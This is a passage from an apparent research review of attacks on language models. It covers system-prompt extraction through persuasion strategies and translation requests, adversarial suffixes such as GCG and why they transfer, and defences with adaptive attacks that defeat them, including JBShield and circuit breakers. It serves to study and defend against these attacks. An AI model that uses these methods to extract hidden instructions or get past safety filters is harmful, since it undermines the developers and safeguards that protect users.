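Some of these differences may be due to chance, because most rows describe a single string. But the attack clearly doesn't need readable words, and a search limited to English words did worse than one that could use any keyboard characters. The attack was weaker on two larger models, getting Llama 2 13B to repeat 62% of the prompt and Vicuna 13B to repeat 40%. All of these are open models from 2023, and the search needed access to their weights.

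### Searching on a stand-in model

An attacker can't compute gradients for an app that runs on a closed model, so *PLeak* (2024) uses an open model as a stand-in, which it calls a shadow model. The attacker collects sample system prompts, searches for a query that makes the shadow model output all or part of them, and then sends that query to the real app. The query also makes the model change its output in a way the attacker can reverse, which could get the text past a filter that looks for the prompt's exact words.

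*PLeak* reports that its attack worked much better than handwritten queries and strings adapted from jailbreaks. Two later comparisons had more mixed results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on four small open models without any defence, and it recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of tests.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested PLeak on larger models with a known system prompt of 1,168 tokens. It scored the extracted text by how closely its meaning matched the real prompt, with 1 as a perfect match. PLeak scored 0.77 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.45 on GPT-4o. Raccoon, a collection of handwritten requests, scored 0.95 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.70 on GPT-4o. The comparison was small, with one system prompt and three attempts per method, but it provides no evidence that optimised queries beat handwritten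 ones on large models.

### Do attackers need strange strings?

Plain English already worked well in 2023. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote five simple requests for the text of the conversation and had GPT-4 reword them in 100 other ways. They measured how much of the prompt appeared, in the right order, in their best guess:

share recovered = length of the longest matching sequence / length of the prompt

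The matching sequence can have gaps. With 90% as the threshold for success, they recovered 87% of prompts from Llama-2-7b-chat and 86% from GPT-4. An attack on one GPT-4 prompt cost less than a dollar. Unlike Geiping and colleagues' prompts, theirs didn't tell the model to keep them secret, so the two results for Llama 2 aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker who could get most prompts by asking had little reason to spend hours finding a gibberish string.

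Zheng and colleagues automated the asking. Their agent, JustAsk, chooses among 28 conversational strategies. Fourteen use a single message, for example to claim authority, flatter the model or request a different format. The other fourteen take several turns, such as starting with a small request and building up to a larger one. People designed the strategies, and the agent learns which ones to use on each model by giving every strategy a score:

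score = success rate + √2 × √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used this strategy. After ten attempts, a strategy that worked in four of eight tries scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26, while one that failed in both of its tries scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent tries the second one again. The second term keeps the agent from abandoning a strategy after a few unlucky failures.

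With up to 20 attempts per model, JustAsk reached its success threshold on all 41 commercial models in January 2026. Asking a model once to reflect on its own guidelines was enough for 33 of them. The other eight, mostly GPT models, required a longer conversation.

The 100% success rate depends on a loose definition of success. An extraction counted as successful if a model's answers to different requests scored at least 0.7 for agreement with each other. At a threshold of 0.8, the success rate falls to 73%, and at 0.85 to 46%. Only one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave the actual wording of its prompt. For 68% of the prompts, JustAsk recovered only a basic identity and general principles about being helpful and safe. Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt, and so could only have described their training, because the researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service for developers,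 who usually write their own system prompts.

The strategies also gave only a modest improvement over a plain request. On Claude Sonnet 4, with a known prompt, a plain request scored about 0.80 however many times the agent repeated it, while JustAsk scored 0.76 after three attempts and 0.89 after ten.

### One secret code and 363 models

Nevan, an audit by Serpa and colleagues, used a stricter test. The model had to print the random 16-character code in its system prompt exactly, and a self-description didn't count. Each character could be any of 62, which gives about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, too many for a model to guess the right one. Every model had the same system prompt, which forbade revealing the code in any form, including poems, translations and riddles.

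The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test software hid the code from the agent and reported only whether a reply contained it. Of the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026, 296 revealed the code at least once and 50 never did. The remaining 17 couldn't be tested, for example because they only produced audio.

The agent worked through the list in rounds, removing each model once it had leaked. It first asked for a French translation of the instructions, which worked on 116 models. Asking for the instructions to be reworded in simpler English worked on another 67. Of the 300 total captures, which include four models released after the audit's cut-off date, 170 involved a language other than English. French accounts for 119 of those, but the agent tried it first, when the easy targets were still on the list. The audit therefore can't show that French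 works better than other languages, or even that changing the language works better than rewording.

A human researcher played a large part, specifying the first techniques and later having the agent search the literature for more. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and captured 59 models. Afterward, the researcher steered it through the hardest models one at a time, but about 2,700 more conversations produced only one more capture.

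Those conversations included some of the odder methods from earlier sections. Glitch tokens and related searches produced nothing in 126 conversations with three open models. Forged system messages and a special persona also failed in 99 conversations with 50 models. These failures are weak evidence that such methods never work, since the agent only used them on models where everything else had failed.

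The 50 models that did not leak include Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and every version of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in the catalogue. Slightly older models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did leak. The newest models from the leading companies therefore seem more resistant, although GPT-5 did not leak and the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

Capturing a code once proves only that the model followed a user's request over its system prompt that time. Serpa and colleagues didn't repeat their attempts systematically, so they can't say how often each model would leak its code. They also point out that a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number than a meaningless code, and that leaking a code doesn't mean the model would answer a dangerous question. A model that didn't leak its code may still do so when someone tries a different method.

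A model can reveal part of a secret by refusing to repeat it. Serpa and colleagues asked Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-pro, which never printed the code, to repeat lists of three-character strings. It repeated all 20 lists that contained no part of the code, but refused 8 of 20 that included the code's first three characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 such lists, and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. There are only 238,328 possible three-character strings, so testing fragments is far easier than guessing the whole code. The researchers didn't try to recover a full code this way.

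### How can an attacker tell that a prompt is real?

Language models are good at inventing plausible system prompts, and an attacker usually has no original to compare the output with. The easiest check is to extract the prompt several times in different ways and see whether the results agree.

Zhang and colleagues built a careful version of this check. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions whose real prompts they knew, to estimate from the other attempts how much of the prompt an extraction contained. Estimates made with at least 90% confidence were right more than 90% of the time on every model they examined except Alpaca 7B, where they were right about 80% of the time.

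JustAsk's version of the check is looser because it only compares overall meaning. Two general statements about being helpful, honest and safe will look alike whether or not either comes from a system prompt. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different companies as its developer, depending on how JustAsk asked, and still passed with a score of 0.77. Of the 41 models, 11 claimed at some point that another company had made them. Zheng and colleagues defend the method with a controlled experiment in which agreement between attempts correlated strongly (0.94) with similarity to the real prompt. But that experiment used known prompts, so it didn't test the method on models with no hidden prompt.

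When a prompt has been published, comparing the extracted text with it is a better check. The text JustAsk got from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt xAI has released. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers compared the text they extracted with instructions that other people had recovered from the software, and one component prompt scored 0.94.

Even a published system prompt may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt in several languages, translated the results back into English and compared them with a version made public nine days earlier. The extractions agreed with one another, but they all lacked the same three sentences from the public version and included one that it didn't have. They think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime. The model might instead have left out the same sentences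 every time, which agreement between the extractions can't rule out.

Planting a code in the system prompt gives the clearest test of whether the prompt leaks, but only someone who can write the prompt can do this. The method is therefore useful for testing a model but can't be used to check someone else's prompt. It also misses partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks. For example, a model could explain every rule in its prompt and still pass the test if it left out the code.

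Zheng and colleagues first planted fake access keys in their test prompts, but gave up because the keys "proved impractical to extract". Serpa and colleagues extracted their code from most of the models they tried. The type of request may explain the difference. JustAsk mostly asks a model to describe its guidelines, and a description need not include a random key. A translation or close rewording is more likely to include it.

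### Telling the model to keep quiet

The cheapest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models from late 2025, using known prompts, and compared it with a much longer warning that described all 28 of JustAsk's strategies. The scores show how close the extracted text was to the real prompt, so lower is better:

| Model | No instruction | Order not to reveal | Warning that describes the attacks |
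|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple order reduced the average score by 6.0%, and the detailed warning reduced it by 18.4%. On Claude, extraction worked slightly better with the simple order than without it.

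These percentages are reductions in a similarity score, not the share of attacks stopped. The test may also understate what the instructions can do, because Zheng and colleagues wrote each test prompt from what the same model had already told them about its guidelines. A model could therefore score fairly high by describing its normal behaviour, without copying a word of the prompt. A better comparison would include a run with no system prompt, to show how high that score is.

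### Checking replies and checking questions

A developer can also put a filter between the model and the user. Zhang and colleagues tried one that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared a run of five words with the system prompt. It stopped all of their plain requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna 13B.

The researchers then asked the models to disguise the prompt in a way that could be reversed. This recovered about 72% of prompts from Llama 2 70B and 35% from Vicuna 33B, but almost none from Alpaca 7B, which couldn't follow the instructions. The filter may get weaker as models get better, though this is based on only three models. Translation can have the same effect. Microsoft's Bing Chat revealed its prompt in Japanese, although the same request in English failed.

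Nayan and colleagues check the user's messages instead. Their system, AdvGuard, first runs a classifier on each message. It also links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large cluster of linked messages, and AdvGuard adds up the strength of the links:

cluster score = sum of the similarities between linked messages

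A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores. A small neural network then uses each cluster's shape to classify it as an attack or something innocent, such as a person revising an essay. If the network classifies it as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The table shows how AdvGuard and other defences did when PLeak attacked Qwen 2.5, the most vulnerable of the four models:

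| Defence | How it works | Exact prompt recovered | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95% | 0.99 |
| Sandwich | Puts protective instructions before and after the user's message | 90% | 0.94 |
| Output filter | Removes the prompt's text from replies | 11% | 0.61 |
| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a version that is harder to extract | 0% | 0.22 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests each reply for a leak and rewrites suspicious ones using a dummy prompt | 0% | 0.22 |
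| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious messages | 1% | 0.21 |

The output filter did well when measured by exact copies alone, but much of the meaning still leaked. PromptKeeper and prompt obfuscation did about as well as AdvGuard here, but AdvGuard has the advantage of not needing access to the system prompt or the replies.

AdvGuard would have trouble with the attacks that worked best elsewhere. Its cluster analysis starts only once a cluster has 30 messages, and a single request worked on most models in the JustAsk study. Until then, AdvGuard depends on its message classifier, which caught only 69% of attack messages by itself in the conversation tests. All the test messages were in English, while more than half of Nevan's captures involved another language. An attacker could also spread the messages over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues excluded from their tests.

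False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of honest messages, though the rate was below 1% in most tests. In the main tests, one message in ten was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were an attack in a real service, AdvGuard could catch nearly all of the 100 attacks in 100,000 messages and still flag about 3,400 honest messages at the 3.4% rate.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

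OWASP advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. According to Serpa and colleagues, its 2025 guidance lists access keys and database passwords among the things that should never be in a system prompt. They add that developers should enforce important rules outside the model. For example, a shop that requires a manager's approval for refunds above $50 can enforce that limit in its payment software, so a customer who extracts or overrides the chatbot's prompt still can't get a larger refund without approval.

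If the prompt contains nothing dangerous, a developer could publish it, as xAI has done with Grok's. Users can then see the company's instructions to the model, and researchers can check their extractions against the real text. Publication may also do little harm, because other people will probably extract the prompt anyway. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections of leaked prompts from more than 30 AI products, and a 2025 study that extracted the prompts of 52 out of 100 popular apps in OpenAI's store despite their protections.

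The reasons to keep prompts private are mostly commercial. The prompt may be the only original part of a small app, and some people sell prompts. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a stolen prompt can help an attacker work out which model an app uses, which gives a competitor both the prompt and the model. They ran the prompt on six candidate models, compared the replies with the app's, and picked the right model for 72% of 60 test apps.

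Another argument for keeping system prompts private is security. Zheng and colleagues warn that a prompt's refusal rules and list of tools can help an attacker plan the next step, although they don't measure this risk. Secrecy at least means the attacker has to extract the prompt first, which seems to take much more work with the newest models than with those of a year ago.

Whether a developer should publish its system prompt depends on what the prompt is worth. A large company whose product is the model loses little by publishing, and its users gain something. A small developer has a fair reason to keep its prompt private, but should assume that a determined competitor will eventually get it.

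## Why do the strings work, and do they work on other models?

A string that looks like gibberish to a person may mean something to the model, or it may disrupt the processing that leads to a refusal. There is evidence for both explanations, and one string could do both. The cause affects whether a string will work on other models. Models trained on similar text may interpret a string the same way or refuse in a similar way, so the same string may work on several of them. A string that depends on a quirk of one model's weights is unlikely to work on others.

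### Does gibberish mean something to the model?

Geiping and colleagues looked for patterns in the strings they had found, most of which were for Llama 2. Many contain fragments of code, which may lead the model to write the output of an imaginary program, where its training in polite conversation seems to matter less. Others include keywords in German, Russian or Chinese. Some imitate Llama 2's role markers or leave a bracket open. The model then often writes the forbidden text, closes the bracket and returns to its normal behavior, as if it had been finishing the user's message.

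These patterns may not be what makes the strings work. Limiting which characters the search can use is a better test. As described earlier, strings of punctuation and symbols still made Llama 2 repeat about 80% of its system prompt. But one such string scored only 9.75% on another task, which was to make a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, against its instructions, and ask for the customer's bank details. Most strings of ordinary keyboard characters produced the whole reply every time, as did a string made only of words.

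One possible reason is that the model can copy the system prompt from its context, but not the promise of a refund. Many of the successful refund strings contained misspelled pieces of that promise. However, symbols alone forced exact digits in the numbers test, so readable pieces may make the search easier without being essential.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether a string can carry meaning. Geiping and colleagues took a request for a joke about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and searched for a string that could replace his name without using its tokens or changing the model's predicted reply. With the string in place of the name, Llama 2 13B told a joke about Altman. The string must have conveyed the name, since nothing else in the request did. But this is a single example, and the string began with letters that resemble "Sam".

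Zou and colleagues noticed that strings tended to become more readable when the search covered several requests and models at once. One string contained an almost grammatical instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with "Sure", which is close to the output the search was optimizing for. This is only an anecdote, but it makes sense because an instruction that many models can follow is one of the few things that could work on all of them.

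*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that a model processes a gibberish trigger as meaningful text and continues it with similar text. In GPT-2's internal representations, triggers that produced racist text lay close to racist sentences, including ones that the search had not used as targets. This closeness is a correlation and could be a side effect of searching for triggers that produce such text.

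### Moving the model away from refusal

A string could also work by keeping the model from treating a request as one it should refuse. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden states:

refusal direction = average hidden state for harmful requests − average hidden state for harmless requests

Subtracting this direction while the model runs makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether suffixes that work on many requests move the hidden state away from refusal. They measured the movement as

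push = (hidden state without suffix · direction) − (hidden state with suffix · direction)

Suppose the refusal direction is (2, 0), and adding a suffix to a request changes the hidden state from (3, 1) to (1, 4). The state's dot product with the refusal direction falls from 6 to 2, so the push is 6 − 2 = 4. The state's second number also rises by 3, but this sideways movement doesn't make the state more or less like refusal.

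Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. Suffixes with a bigger push succeeded more often on all four models. With the other measurements at their averages, when the push was larger by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), the odds of success were about 3 times as high on Llama 3.2 1B and 21 to 37 times as high on the other three. Sideways movement mattered less, and its effect differed between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

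The link between push and success could be partly circular, because a model that is about to comply for any reason will probably have a hidden state farther from refusal. Ball and colleagues therefore changed GCG's loss to reward a bigger push. The best setting raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Of the six settings they tried, four helped and two made the attack worse. So the push seems to cause some of the success, but it has been much more useful for predicting which suffixes work than for finding better ones.

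The earlier experiment on re-split requests is stronger causal evidence about refusal in general, because restoring the model's internal signal of harmfulness made it refuse again. But the refusal direction doesn't explain every adversarial string. In the numbers test, for example, the string had to make the model output exact digits, which takes much more than avoiding a refusal.

### How a suffix takes over the end of the prompt

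The last few tokens a chat model reads before replying come from the chat template and mark the start of its turn. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that GCG suffixes affect the reply mainly through these tokens. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

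The researchers then blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks, and nearly all of them failed. Blocking the reply from attending to the suffix only occasionally stopped an attack.

Blocking the connection might have stopped attacks only because the suffix no longer produced an agreeable opening. To check, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the opening for the model and blocked the connection again. This still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than make the model start its answer agreeably.

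The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of attacks. The two attacks in each pair made the same request with different suffixes, and only one succeeded. Copying the attention layers' output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Both experiments change the model's internal processing, so their results are causal evidence.

To measure how strongly a suffix dominates the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated its share of what the attention layer adds there:

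share = (suffix's contribution · total) / (length of total)²

For example, suppose the total is (4, 0), with (3, 1) from the suffix and (1, −1) from the request. The suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 25%. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. The researchers call this hijacking.

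More universal suffixes hijacked more strongly. This is a correlation, but hijacking probably helps make a suffix universal, because rewarding it during the search made suffixes up to five times as universal, and suppressing it at least halved the success of attacks.

Hijacking and the push away from refusal may be two descriptions of the same effect. If the request has little influence on the hidden state where the model starts its reply, that state should look less like the one for a harmful request. The model can still answer the request, probably because the tokens of the reply can attend to it directly.

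This account fits suffixes better than strings in other positions. Eddoubi and colleagues found that when a successful string came before the request, the model gave more attention to the request in most layers. The two studies also measured different things, attention in one and contribution in the other, and a token can receive little attention and still contribute a lot.

### Removing attention heads and redirecting them

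If a few attention heads were responsible for refusal, removing them should make the model comply. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, tested this on three open models whose system prompt told them to refuse harmful requests. In each model, they found the 20 heads that gave the most attention to the system prompt during a reply. They set those heads' output to zero and sent 50 harmful requests.

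They also searched for five tokens to put before the user's message that would draw attention away from the system prompt. This is possible because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, the same limit that leads to attention sinks. If "old" is the total of the exponentiated attention scores for the existing tokens and "added" is the total for the new ones, then

new attention to system prompt = previous attention × old / (old + added)

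If the exponentiated attention scores of the new tokens add up to three times the total for all the existing tokens, attention to the system prompt falls to a quarter of what it was, for example from 8% to 2%. In one example on Mistral 7B, 76% of an attention head's attention was on the system prompt. After five tokens were added, 74% was on those tokens, and the model complied.

Removing the heads had almost no effect, but the added tokens worked often on two of the models:

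| Model | Refusals lost when 20 heads were removed | Requests that changed from refusal to compliance with five added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 of 49 (2.0%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 of 50 (0%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

Srivastava and Panda argue that the rest of the model makes up for a missing head, but that a head attending to the wrong tokens still produces output, which later layers use as if it were reliable. If they are right, a developer can't find out whether a model's refusals are robust just by removing parts of the model.

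The gap is good evidence that the model can refuse without these particular heads, but weaker evidence that redirecting them caused the compliance. The attack targeted the three layers with the most attention to the system prompt rather than the same 20 heads, and the added tokens could also affect the rest of the model. Srivastava and Panda also chose the heads by how much they attended to the system prompt, not by how much they contributed to refusal. A cleaner experiment would change only those heads' attention weights and add no tokens.

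A preliminary test with ten requests also raises doubts about the explanation. On Mistral, tokens optimised directly for compliance, with no attention target, worked on four requests, the same number as the attention-based tokens used in the main test. On Llama 3, the compliance-only tokens worked on none, while the attention-based tokens worked on three. Targeting attention may therefore help on some models and not others.

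The success rates may also be too high. Srivastava and Panda counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, and say this can't inflate the results. But in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the same kind of scoring gave GCG a much higher success rate on Llama 2 than a trained classifier did. Confused replies could account for part of the 36% and 30% success rates.

Gemma may have resisted because the heads that attend to its system prompt are spread over more layers. Nine of the top 20 heads in Llama 3 are in its first layer, while Gemma's top 20 are spread across 14 layers, with at most three in any one layer. Srivastava and Panda acknowledge that three models are too few to establish this, since the models also differ in training and tokenisers.

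### Zou and colleagues' strings on closed models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They searched for a suffix that worked on 25 harmful requests and on two sizes of Vicuna at once. For another suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, also an open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests:

| Target model | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes |
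|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures in the last column allow for several tries by the attacker, and PaLM 2 produced eight replies each time, so those figures overstate what a single message could do. But even a single suffix greatly raised the success rate on most of these models, which is surprising because their tokenisers split the strings differently from Vicuna's.

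Meade and colleagues reported in 2024 that universal strings often fail to transfer to other models. This is compatible with Zou and colleagues' results, in which success rates ranged from 2.1% to 86.6% depending on the target model. Their study is good evidence that a string *can* transfer, but not that a typical string will. Success also varied by model for the AmpleGCG-Plus strings described earlier, which worked far more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

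### When does a string transfer?

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why strings found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Such training is a form of distillation, and earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better between models related by distillation. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by training models on the output of Claude and GPT-4, then checking whether strings found on those models worked better on the originals. Until someone runs that test, the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it applies to only one pair of models.

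Using several source models can also help with some targets. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the rate on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%.

Searching for longer can make a string work less well on other models. In Zou and colleagues' run with four source models, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the source models didn't get worse. The later changes probably fitted the string to details that only the source models shared.

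In *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues start with ten searches of 30 steps each. They keep the four most promising strings and continue each for 50 steps, for a total of 500 steps, the same as one ordinary GCG run. They score each string by combining its average loss with its loss on the requests where it does worst. Suppose string A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 on four requests, and string B has a loss of 1.1 on all four. A has the lower average, 1.0 compared with 1.1, but will probably fail on the fourth request, so the method can rank B higher.

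Xiao and colleagues searched on Llama 2 7B and chose the final string before trying it on any other model. Across seven target models, their method's average success rate was 69.7%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary GCG. The rate rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 44.8% to 56.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma 7B. The comparison doesn't include the success rate without a string, which matters because models like Vicuna answer some harmful requests anyway. Neither closed model is close to the strongest available in late 2026.

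Strings can also transfer better one way between two models than the other. Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Llama was harder to attack, so a string strong enough to work on it may have had more than enough effect on Qwen. For the Llama strings, a bigger push away from Qwen's refusal direction again predicted success on Qwen. This suggests that the two models represent refusal in similar ways, although too few Qwen strings worked on Llama to test the same pattern there.

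### A string, a method or a weakness

Saying that an attack "transfers" can mean that the same string works on another model, that the same search method finds a new string that works on it, or that both models share an underlying weakness. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

A string found on one model works inconsistently on others, and transfers best to models that are similar to the first or easier to attack. The methods for finding strings transfer much better, provided the attacker has the new model's weights. GCG has found working strings for many open models, and the algorithms in the *Claudini* project worked on models they had not been developed on. Srivastava and Panda's method also worked on two model families, but produced different tokens for each.

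There is good evidence that small open models share an underlying weakness. The push away from refusal predicted success on all four models that Ball and colleagues tested, and Ben-Tov and colleagues confirmed their main results on versions of Qwen and Llama as well as Gemma. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on closed models because that requires access to the models' internal states. Zou and colleagues suggest that strings may transfer to some extent between any language models trained on similar sources. That would make the weakness quite general, but the failures on Claude 2 show that it doesn't guarantee that a string will work.

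Those failures may not mean that a model is robust. Part of Claude 2's resistance seemed to come from a filter in its chat interface that checked messages before the model answered. Zou and colleagues got past the filter in at least one case by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and nearly all of them then worked with the suffix.

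### What happens to a string when its model is updated

An updated model is a different model, so a string found before the update must transfer to the new version to keep working. A small update may leave it working, just as strings found on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger versions of Vicuna. A larger change to the weights, a new tokeniser or a new chat template is more likely to break it.

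Strings that force an exact text are especially fragile. If a model update lowers the chance of each of 15 target tokens from 99% to 80%, the chance of the whole text falls from 86% to 3.5%. A jailbreak can still work after larger changes to the model because many different replies count as success.

A developer can also filter out a known string or train the model to refuse it. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their results before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working. They were much less sure that anyone could fix the underlying problem.

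If the updated model is open, an attacker can run the search again, perhaps starting from the old string. If it is closed, they can try strings found on other models, which may not transfer, or search using whatever information the service returns. Updating an open model protects only the people who install the update, because the old string still works on every copy of the old version.

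## Which defences hold, and against which attackers?

Updating a model can stop a known string, but developers also need to stop strings that nobody has found yet. They can block or alter suspicious input, train the model to resist attacks, monitor its internal states, or check its replies. Most of these defences work against people who reuse old attacks, but far fewer work against adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence.

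### Filters for improbable text

Most GCG strings don't resemble ordinary language, so a filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The filter calculates each message's perplexity with a small reference model and blocks messages that score above a threshold.

Suppose a request has ten tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of 10%. The perplexity is 10. An attacker then adds a suffix of ten tokens with a probability of 0.01% each. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30 and 9.21, so

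perplexity = exp((10 × 2.30 + 10 × 9.21) / 20) ≈ 316

A filter with a threshold of 100 would block this message. But perplexity is averaged over the whole message, so if the request had 90 ordinary tokens instead of ten, the perplexity would be only about 20. The filter can still catch the suffix by checking a few tokens at a time, because a ten-token window that covers just the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

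These filters take little compute, and one blocked every attack in Jeong and colleagues' SlotGCG tests. They also block some innocent messages, because the reference model can assign low probabilities to code, unusual names and languages it handles poorly. Their main weakness is fluent text. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that attackers can search for readable strings instead of gibberish. If the tokens in such a string have a typical probability of 5%, its perplexity is only 20.

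### Altering the input

A gibberish suffix often depends on exact tokens, so changing a few characters may break it. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a message, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Suppose a suffix survives these changes 20% of the time. With five copies, the chance that it survives in at least three is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

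A persuasive request in plain English might survive 90% of the time, for which the same calculation gives 99%. Voting therefore helps against fragile strings but not robust ones. It also takes five times as much computing and can corrupt legitimate messages that depend on exact characters, such as code.

Changing characters in the message can even help an attacker, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' tests on OLMo 2. Having another model paraphrase the message avoids misspellings, but a good paraphrase preserves whatever made a readable jailbreak persuasive.

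Erase-and-check offers a limited guarantee. It deletes tokens from the message and checks whether what remains is harmful. If an attacker adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a checker that catches the plain request must also catch it with the suffix. That takes 21 checks. But if the 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 60-token message, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose which ones to delete. The guarantee doesn't cover a request that the attacker has reworded, and every extra check is another chance to block an innocent message.

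### Training against attacks

A developer can also collect attacks and train the model to resist them, but research on image classifiers suggests that a fixed collection isn't enough. Training gave meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks on the current model at every stage, and only against the type of attack they used. This is slow with language models because a single GCG search can take most of an hour. Consistency training protected small models from unusual splits but not reliably from suffixes.

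StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against it and got the protected model to print a chosen phrase in every case they tested. Most of the successful attacks imitated system-level instructions.

### Defences inside the model

Circuit breakers are also a form of training, but they target the model's internal states. The model learns to disrupt its representations of harmful content, so a harmful reply becomes incoherent as the model writes it.

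Estimates of how well circuit breakers work have depended heavily on the attack. Ordinary GCG rarely beat them on Llama 3, but Geisler and colleagues' improved objective often did, and Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% success rate. Derya and Sunar cite another 100% result, from Schwinn and Geisler, who made only three changes to an attack in the defence's original evaluation. That attack alters embeddings directly, so it requires access to the model's weights.

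JBShield checks a model's hidden states for two signals, one indicating harmful content and the other a jailbreak, and flags a message only if both are above their thresholds. Its developers tried to adapt GCG-based attacks to the defence by modifying them to weaken the harm signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. They reported a 0% success rate for these attacks on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar adapted GCG more effectively against JBShield. An attacker only has to keep one of JBShield's two signals below its threshold, so their version suppresses the harm signal but not the jailbreak signal. It also pushes the model's hidden states away from the refusal direction. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. With JBShield's mitigation component, it still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with different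 numbers of examples didn't fix the problem.

They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely a message's hidden states match the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual that combination is:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

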